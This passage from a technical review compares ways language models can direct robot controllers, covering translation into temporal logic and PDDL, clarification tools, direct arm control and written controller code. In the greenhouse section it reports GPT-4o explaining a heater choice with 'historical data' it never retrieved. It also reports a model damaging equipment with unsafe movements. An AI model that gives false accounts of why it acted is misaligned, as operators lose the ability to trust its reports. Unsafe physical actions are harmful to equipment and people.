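*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) separates four tests of a translated formula. Software must be able to parse it, some behaviour must satisfy it, and some behaviour must violate it. It must also be equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that the same behaviours satisfy both.

A program can run the first three tests on any formula, and both kitchen formulas pass them. The fourth test needs a formula already known to be correct. Benchmarks include one, but a user with a new instruction has none.

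*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that leading models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time. It gives no comparable figure for how often the meaning is correct, but it finds no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

For PDDL, Dantas and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024. GPT-4o's planning problems were well-formed in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model with extra training on such problems got 34.2% correct. The range from 24.8 to 34.2% describes two models on this one benchmark, not the 38 studies. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low in certainty.

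Part of the gap comes from the size of the task. The models had to write the whole problem file, and more than half of the block problems in the collection contain 41 to 60 statements. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each statement right, independently of the others, it would write a fully correct 50-statement file only 22% of the time.

The models also kept adding object types that the supplied domain did not have, because two of the three domains often appear elsewhere in versions that use them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

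The test is also stricter than a user might be. A goal that omits (on-table b1) counts as wrong, even though a planner that finds the shortest plan would leave block 1 where it was and produce the result the user asked for. From a different starting state, the same omission could produce the wrong tower.

Other errors do change the meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It reports that the model found 98.5% of the basic propositions, such as "the system is in a valid mode", but often connected them wrongly. One formula required an output to be set as soon as the system entered a mode, which the original requirement did not demand. The paper calls such cases "silent failures" because the formula parses and nothing warns the user. Some of the reward functions for health workers' calls failed similarly.

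### Short goals and newer models

Early results on PDDL depended heavily on how explicit the instruction was. *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 was almost always right when the instruction spelled out every block's position in order, but only 14.5% of the time when several blocks had the same colour. When asked for two oranges on a table in a scene without oranges, the model added two oranges to the problem.

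In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a narrower task. The models received a domain, a list of objects and a goal, such as "Eliminate bot b1". They had to write only the goal in PDDL, or explain why PDDL could not express it with the domain provided. An explanation was the right answer for 45 of the 90 goals. Colleagues at the researchers' company wrote the goals, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL.

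The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96% of the goals right, and the worst, GPT-4.1, got 92%. The difference is only three goals, and each model tried each goal only once, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

The published percentages work out to 33 errors across all six models. In 18 of these errors, the model wrote a goal for a request that the domain could not express. In nine, it refused a request that the domain could express, and in one, it made a syntax error. The remaining errors, about five in 270 attempts at expressible requests, were goals that parsed but had the wrong meaning.

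These scores are much higher than Planetarium's, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to show how much models improved between the two studies. Balyo and colleagues did not ask models for the starting state, which a program can extract from the game, and half the score depended on refusing correctly. Their result suggests that current models can translate short goals well when somebody else has described the world.

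The 18 unwarranted goals are the more serious problem because a planner would act on them. One request, to eliminate two bots within ten seconds, was inexpressible because the domain had no way to measure time. A model could write a goal that only requires both bots to be gone, and the planner would achieve it whether or not it met the deadline. An earlier prompt led to many more of these errors. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons a goal might be inexpressible. Permission to decline had similarly helped language models that plan for robots.

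### Correcting a formula piece by piece

The nl2spec tool lets users repair a formula without rewriting all of it. When the language model translates a sentence into a formula, it also produces pairs that each match part of the sentence with part of the formula. The user can edit, add or delete pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again with the corrected pairs in its prompt.

The tool first translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to be true at all times. Changing the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b" produced the intended formula, G(a → b), which requires b only when a is true.

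Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate and received 36. Codex, a model from 2022, translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly on the first attempt. After at most three rounds of editing, the total rose to 31 (86.1%). The remaining five included "Once a happened, b won't happen again", which the researchers had to translate by hand.

The first figure partly reflects ambiguity rather than poor translation. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, and Cosler and colleagues accepted only the meaning the expert intended. One of these sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that b should be true at the same step as a or at the next one, which is written G(a → (b ∨ X b)). The tool's formula required b exactly two steps later.

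The second figure shows that editing the pairs can repair most formulas, but it does not show that ordinary users could make those edits. The researchers knew which formula each expert wanted, whereas a user would have to notice the mistake without a reference and then type a fragment such as "b ∨ X b", which requires some knowledge of the logic.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had language models translate requirements into formulas and explain which phrase led to which part of the formula. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 software requirements and concluded that such models are becoming useful assistants for partly automated translation. A person still has to decide whether the formula is right.

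### Asking before translating

ClarifySTL asks its questions in English before it writes the final formula. It first looks for vague wording, such as a missing number or time limit, and then for ambiguous wording, which has more than one reading. For an ambiguous sentence, a language model writes several candidate formulas and translates them back into English. The system then asks about the point where the candidates differ. For the kitchen instruction, a good question would be whether the robot's current stay at its charger counts as a visit.

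Fang and colleagues trained separate detectors to decide when to ask. The table shows how often different judges classified sentences correctly on their test set.

| Who checked the sentences | Vague wording | Ambiguous wording |
|---|---|---|
| Five general language models | 51–68% | 43–55% |
| Three computer science students | 79% | 72% |
| ClarifySTL's detectors | 91% | 93% |

The general models did little better than guessing on ambiguity. The students, who had received basic training in the logic, missed or misjudged more than a quarter of the cases. The detectors' scores may be inflated, because GPT-4o created the faulty sentences for both training and testing by rewriting clear ones. The detectors did about as well on faulty sentences from two existing data sets, but those are largely synthetic too.

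Ten people then answered the system's questions about faulty requirements. Depending on the data set and the kind of fault, 92 to 98% of the resulting formulas were correct. When general language models had to find the faults and write the questions themselves, 58 to 82% were correct. All ten people had at least three years' experience with signal temporal logic, so they would have understood the purpose of a question about a time interval.

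Asking questions before translating does not always help. Fang and colleagues conclude that interactive methods beat direct translation, but for the five general models this was true on only one of the two data sets. All five did worse with questions on the other, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's formulas agreed with the reference on 72.4% of test signals with direct translation and 68.9% with questions.

A clear answer can also get lost in the final translation. In the paper's main example, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ should decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much x₂ should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers 0.5, and the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The printed formula is

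F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The 30 seconds in the second part of the formula start at time zero. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula still restricts x₂ only during the first 30 seconds. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, not to fall by 0.5. This may be a slip in the illustration, but a user who checked only the clarified sentence would not have caught it.

*ConformalNL2LTL* asks for help only when the model is unsure. It uses 200 solved examples to calculate how confident the model must be to reach the user's chosen success rate. On similar instructions, it asked for help with none at a 95% target and 4% at a 99% target. However, the model can be confident about a reading the user did not intend, and the success rate applies only to instructions like those in the examples.

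### Whether people notice a wrong formula

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could check formal rules for a game of capture the flag. Of the 62 participants, 49 had little or no familiarity with formal methods. Each received 30 game positions with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them.

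On average, the participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The participants usually recognised valid rules, but when the rules allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Some questions presented the rules as formulas, some as indented English text and others as a decision tree, but the format made no significant difference. People with more knowledge of formal methods did somewhat better. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

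The participants' task was harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, because they also had to work out whether the rules were enough to win. Siu and colleagues report that *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that people with some training often made mistakes when translating English into formulas but did well when translating formulas into English. People may therefore be able to read what a formula requires but find it much harder to notice what it fails to rule out. For example, the owner with the wet floor would need to notice that formula 1 permits a trip through the hall.

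A plain-language summary, like the one a car passenger confirms, might not show this either. An example path would be easier to judge. When two candidate formulas are not equivalent, software can usually find a path that satisfies only one of them. The owner could then say, without knowing any logic, whether "kitchen, hall, kitchen, study" would be acceptable.

### What a verifier guarantees

When a verifier approves a plan, the plan satisfies the formula if the verifier's model of the world is accurate. A proof is stronger evidence than test runs because it can cover every case in the model.

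The guarantee covers the execution step but not the translation, because the verifier compares the plan with the formula, not with the user's intention. Dantas and colleagues warn that passing verification against a wrong formula gives false assurance, since the plan may still be unsafe. If the owner meant formula 2 and the language model wrote formula 1, the verifier would approve a trip across the wet floor because the trip satisfies formula 1.

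## Alternatives to a separate controller, and how the interfaces compare

In every system so far, language sets the goal and another program chooses the actions. A language model could instead choose each movement or write the code for a new controller. Both alternatives have become more practical as language models have improved, and on some tasks they now do better than a trained policy.

### A language model that moves the arms itself

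In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control two simulated robot arms with no learned policy in between. At each turn, Astra receives three camera images, the current position of both grippers, and how far its last move missed the target. It replies with up to 14 numbers, which set the position, angle and opening of each gripper. Conventional software then calculates the joint movements and carries them out.

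Astra had 50 attempts at each of 42 tasks, with up to 100 turns per attempt. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 learned policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same setup, so conclusions about whether language models can do these tasks may be out of date within one model generation.

Astra narrowly outperformed the policies, but unlike them, it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while the best policy did so in under 5%. But Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59% of attempts. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. In one failed attempt at the tower, Astra knocked over the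 blocks already standing while reaching for the next one.

Astra often seemed to interpret the task correctly but fail at the movement, which suggests that most of these failures were in execution. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the prompt included a successful demonstration with pictures, and to 12.9% when the demonstration was only text. Astra did much better on tasks that depend more on memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), it completed 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), while the best learned policy on the same leaderboard completed 60.8%.

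Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real robots after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 attempts they kept was a full success, but these attempts are a selected sample, so they don't give a reliable success rate.

### What direct control costs

Zhang and colleagues do not report response times or prices. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports how long Astra took to reply and how many tokens (fragments of text and images) it processed. For 30 seconds of simulated locomotion, Astra needed 250 replies averaging about 40 seconds each, so the simulator had to pause for almost three hours in total. A real robot cannot pause in mid-step to wait for a reply.

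*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimated that directly controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models tested could give 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second without extended reasoning, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The delay matters less for an arm bolted to a table, because the arm can wait between moves without falling over.

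Direct control also uses a lot of computation. The Galbot Team's 50 direct attempts at two-armed tasks used 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million per attempt. When the learned policy π0.5 proposed the movements and Astra only approved or corrected them, usage fell to about 12 million tokens per attempt. The table shows how the two arrangements performed.

| Tasks | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
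|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-armed tasks, success | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Ten one-armed tasks, success | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| Ten tasks with robot hands, score out of 100 | 17 | 62 | 44 |

The policy helped most on tasks that it had trained on and that required difficult movements. On the two-armed tasks, 86% of the steps followed its proposals, and Astra supplied the rest. The one-armed tasks mostly involved picking up the right object and putting it somewhere. The policy had not trained on them, so its proposals were often not useful.

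Earlier language models were worse at working with a policy. Berman and colleagues had several of them supervise a policy on familiar household tasks, and every combination did worse than the policy alone. One of the strongest models lost points by overriding the policy's proposals when they would have succeeded.

### A greenhouse controlled by a prompt

Slow systems are better suited to direct control by a language model. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, had GPT-4o keep a small greenhouse at a target temperature by setting the heater's power and switching a fan on or off. In some versions, GPT-4o could also look up records of earlier experiments or test its choices with a model that predicts the temperature.

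Rasheed and colleagues changed only the prompt, making minimal fan use the first priority and an accurate temperature the second. Every version then used the fan less. The versions with a prediction model cut fan use the most, but they also strayed further from the target temperature when the target fell, because the fan was the main way to cool the greenhouse.

The new prompt works somewhat like a higher penalty weight on fan use. But it only ranks the priorities, without setting how much temperature error is worth accepting to save a minute of fan use, as a weight would. Taken literally, the prompt would justify never using the fan, so a larger temperature error does not necessarily come from misreading it.

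A follow-up by Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) shows how differently models can interpret such a prompt. When the prompt put minimal heater use first, Mistral 7B almost stopped heating and missed the target by 6.5°C on average. Qwen-3 14B also used the heater less, but its average error was only 0.1°C. Østensen and colleagues regard Mistral's result as a failure to balance two aims. Qwen presumably did what they wanted, but in one respect Mistral followed the stated order more closely. Mistral also made a clear mistake by trying to regulate the temperature with the fan, which mainly cools the box.

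The models also explain each choice, but the explanations can be wrong. In one of Rasheed and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o failed to retrieve the records it was supposed to use from an earlier experiment. It still set the heater to 75%, turned the fan on, and cited "historical data". An operator would need to check the log as well as the explanation to see that it had no such data.

### Controllers written as code

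A language model can avoid the delay by writing a program that runs without it. In Carvalho and Nolfi (2025), *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, the model describes a strategy, turns it into if-then rules, and writes the rules as Python code. A simulator runs the program, and the model revises it using the score and the last 20 steps of sensor readings and actions. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, this usually produced an optimal or nearly optimal controller.

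*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined this idea with an evolutionary search. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote programs for landing a simulated spacecraft, and the search kept those that scored best. After about 200 calls to GPT-4o, the best program had 59 lines. In a simplified excerpt, the program fires the main engine when the craft's descent speed exceeds 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at medium altitude and 0.2 near the ground. An engineer who wanted a gentler descent could see which numbers to change.

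This program succeeded in 70% of landings, compared with 60% for a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The network had the higher average score, 214 against 143.6. A landing counted as successful only if it scored at least 200, so a safe landing that wasted fuel could count as a failure. The 70% is for the best program found, and five shorter searches averaged 40%. Guo and colleagues scored each program over ten landings. If the success rates come from samples of that size, 70% and 60% differ by one landing.

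This comparison used a fixed scoring formula, so the user's words did not affect the scores. The results support the claim that a language model can write a competent, readable controller, but not that it can write one to suit a new request.

GPT-6 Astra has also written controllers for movements too fast for it to direct one by one. Zhang and colleagues had it write a program that sends 45 joint commands to two simulated hands at a piano, 20 times a second. After 33 attempts, the program scored 0.902 out of 1 on a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle", where both wrong and missing notes lower the score, compared with 0.886 for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The program scored 0.903 on a C major scale that it had never played, but only 0.556 on a D major scale, so a program that works on one task still needs testing on similar ones.

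### Code for a swarm of robots

Code is harder to judge when many robots run it at once, because the result depends on how they interact. For a master's thesis at the University of Konstanz, *Training LLMs to translate Mission Descriptions in Natural Language*, Jandeleit (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write behaviour trees for robot swarms. A behaviour tree is a branching program that checks conditions and selects from a set of ready-made movements. The training examples came from AutoMoDe-Maple, an existing method that searches for a good tree in simulation and takes roughly two and a half hours per mission.

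The language model could write a tree without this search, but its trees did worse on average than AutoMoDe's. AutoMoDe scored about twice as high in missions to carry objects, and many of the language model's swarms scored close to zero in missions to gather at a marked circle. The two methods scored about equally on forming a line between two places and on spreading out over an area.

The result for spreading out is less impressive than the scores alone make it look. In the language model's best example, the robots did not move, because their starting positions already fitted the target area. Jandeleit observes that standing still seems to be the model's general strategy for these missions and questions whether it is the desired behaviour.

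Some of the trees were also invalid and crashed the simulator. This happened in more than a fifth of gathering missions with small training sets, but much less often with more examples. The mission descriptions were also incomplete. One printed description of a gathering mission gives the arena's size and the circles' positions but omits the instruction to gather. AutoMoDe uses a scoring formula instead of the description, so it had information that the language model lacked.

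### What a separate controller still offers

Speed is the clearest advantage of a separate controller over direct control. The humanoid policy and the car's planner both act many times a second, while Astra can take 40 seconds to reply. If the language model writes code instead, the finished program can be just as fast, so speed is not a reason to prefer a separate controller over that approach.

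A separate controller can also limit the damage from a bad translation. The corridor robot never hit a pedestrian in its simulated tests because the language model could not change the rule against collisions. Software can limit direct commands too. For example, Zhang and colleagues' interface rejected targets outside a permitted region, but a gripper can still hit something on its way to a permitted target. A separate controller is not necessarily safe either, as the simulated car crash showed.

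Direct control requires a new output from the language model for every movement, whereas a separate controller no longer needs the language model once the goal is set. The controller can therefore keep working if the connection fails, and an update to the language model cannot change how a stored policy behaves or invalidate earlier tests of it.

Finally, many organisations already have a controller that works. The programme that phones mothers in India had years of field results, and replacing its controller just to accept requests in plain language would have discarded that evidence. Existing controllers also supply skills that language models lack. None of the models that Berman and colleagues tested could make a simulated humanoid stand up from a collapsed position by controlling its joints or writing code. With a trained walking policy for a four-legged robot, the models only had to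 choose its speed and direction, and could complete simple navigation tasks.

### The interfaces side by side

The table compares the interfaces using figures from published systems. Where the language model produces only an embedding, the numbers are the ones a second network produces from it.

| Interface | What the language model outputs | How many numbers | Can a person read them? | When language comes in | What limits the result | How a misreading shows up |
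|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Gripper targets | Up to 14 per move | Yes | Before every move | The model's speed and precision | In the next movement |
| Controller code | A program | 59 lines for the lander | Yes, with programming skills | While the model writes and revises | Situations the program covers | In the code or a test run |
| Force field | An embedding | 8 to 200 | Yes, as arrows | Once, before the run | Arrows that cannot react to the cells | Arrows point the wrong way |
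| Electrical pulse | An embedding | 1 | Yes | Before each pulse | Behaviours that pulse length affects | The pulse is far too long or short |
| Cost weights | Scores and a reference speed | 7 | Yes, but their effect is hard to predict | At each request | Terms in the cost function | In the summary, or only in the ride |
| Network weights | An embedding | 40,000 to 740,000 | No | Once per task | Tasks in the training data | The robot does a different task |
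| Command vector | A reward function, for example | 256 per command | No | Once per behaviour, or for a sequence | Behaviours the policy has learned | A natural but wrong movement |
| Reward code | A formula | A few multipliers | Yes, but their effect is hard to predict | Before training | Facts available to the formula | In simulated outcomes |
| Formal statement | A logical formula | Few, mostly limits and deadlines | Yes, with training | Before planning | Conditions the logic can express | A valid plan the user did not want |

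A short list of numbers can be hard to check. A passenger could read the seven numbers the car's planner receives and still not know how the car will drive. The 200 numbers of a force field are easier to judge when drawn as arrows.

How easily a user can correct a mistake depends on when the system uses language. With direct commands, the user can say "a bit to the left" and the model can apply it to the next move. A hypernetwork needs a complete new task description, and a new reward function may require retraining. But a system that uses language only once gives the user a fixed result to inspect before anything moves.

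### "Go slower, but do not stop"

Nobody has tried the same instruction with all of these interfaces, so the following example is only an illustration. "Go slower" depends on the current speed and gives no amount. "Do not stop" sets a lower limit but leaves unclear whether the robot may stop for an obstacle or at its destination. The errors below seem the most likely, given how each system works.

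With direct commands, the language model would probably interpret the sentence correctly and choose shorter moves. But at 40 seconds per reply, the arm would spend most of its time stopped while the model worked out the next move.

If the model writes code, that code might apply "slower" repeatedly instead of once. A program that runs 20 times a second and halves the current speed each time would reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value within half a second. A programmer could spot this error in the code, and it would be obvious in a test run.

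The force-field network evolved on only one instruction, "form a cluster", so its arrows for this sentence would be largely arbitrary. They might push the cells against a wall, where the cells would stop. For a xenobot, the system would probably choose a one-second pulse, which may do nothing. If that does nothing, the xenobot would carry out only the second half of the instruction.

A planner's cost weights can express "slower" more easily than "do not stop". The planner with two cost weights can slow down without stopping, because no positive weights bring its speed to zero. But a real car's cost function has other terms, and in traffic the lowest-cost plan may be to stop. The most likely error is that the car slows down as requested but then stops at a junction, despite the promise in the summary that it would keep moving.

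A hypernetwork like TeNet's does not receive the robot's current speed, so it could give a robot running at 1.5 metres per second a policy for running at 2. The robot would speed up, and the user could not tell why from the network weights.

A language model writing reward code might subtract the speed v from the reward, which makes standing still the best option. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for any movement would not help much, because a robot creeping at 0.01 metres per second would score 0.09, while one walking at 0.5 metres per second would score −0.4. The robot would keep moving, but far more slowly than the user wanted.

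Suppose the language model avoids that mistake when using a command vector and rewards only speeds between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second. The conversion of this reward into 256 numbers is approximate, so standing still could have almost the same implied reward as walking slowly. The humanoid might then stand in a relaxed, natural pose that would look deliberate.

A formal translation might be G(0 < v < v₀), where v₀ is the robot's speed when the user speaks. No plan can satisfy this, because G ("always") includes the present moment, when v still equals v₀. A planner would report the problem, and the model could change the formula so that the upper limit applies only from the next step. The formula would still have an error that is harder to notice, because it forbids the robot to stop at any time. A verifier would therefore approve a plan that keeps the robot circling outside its destination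 and reject one that ends with it parked there.
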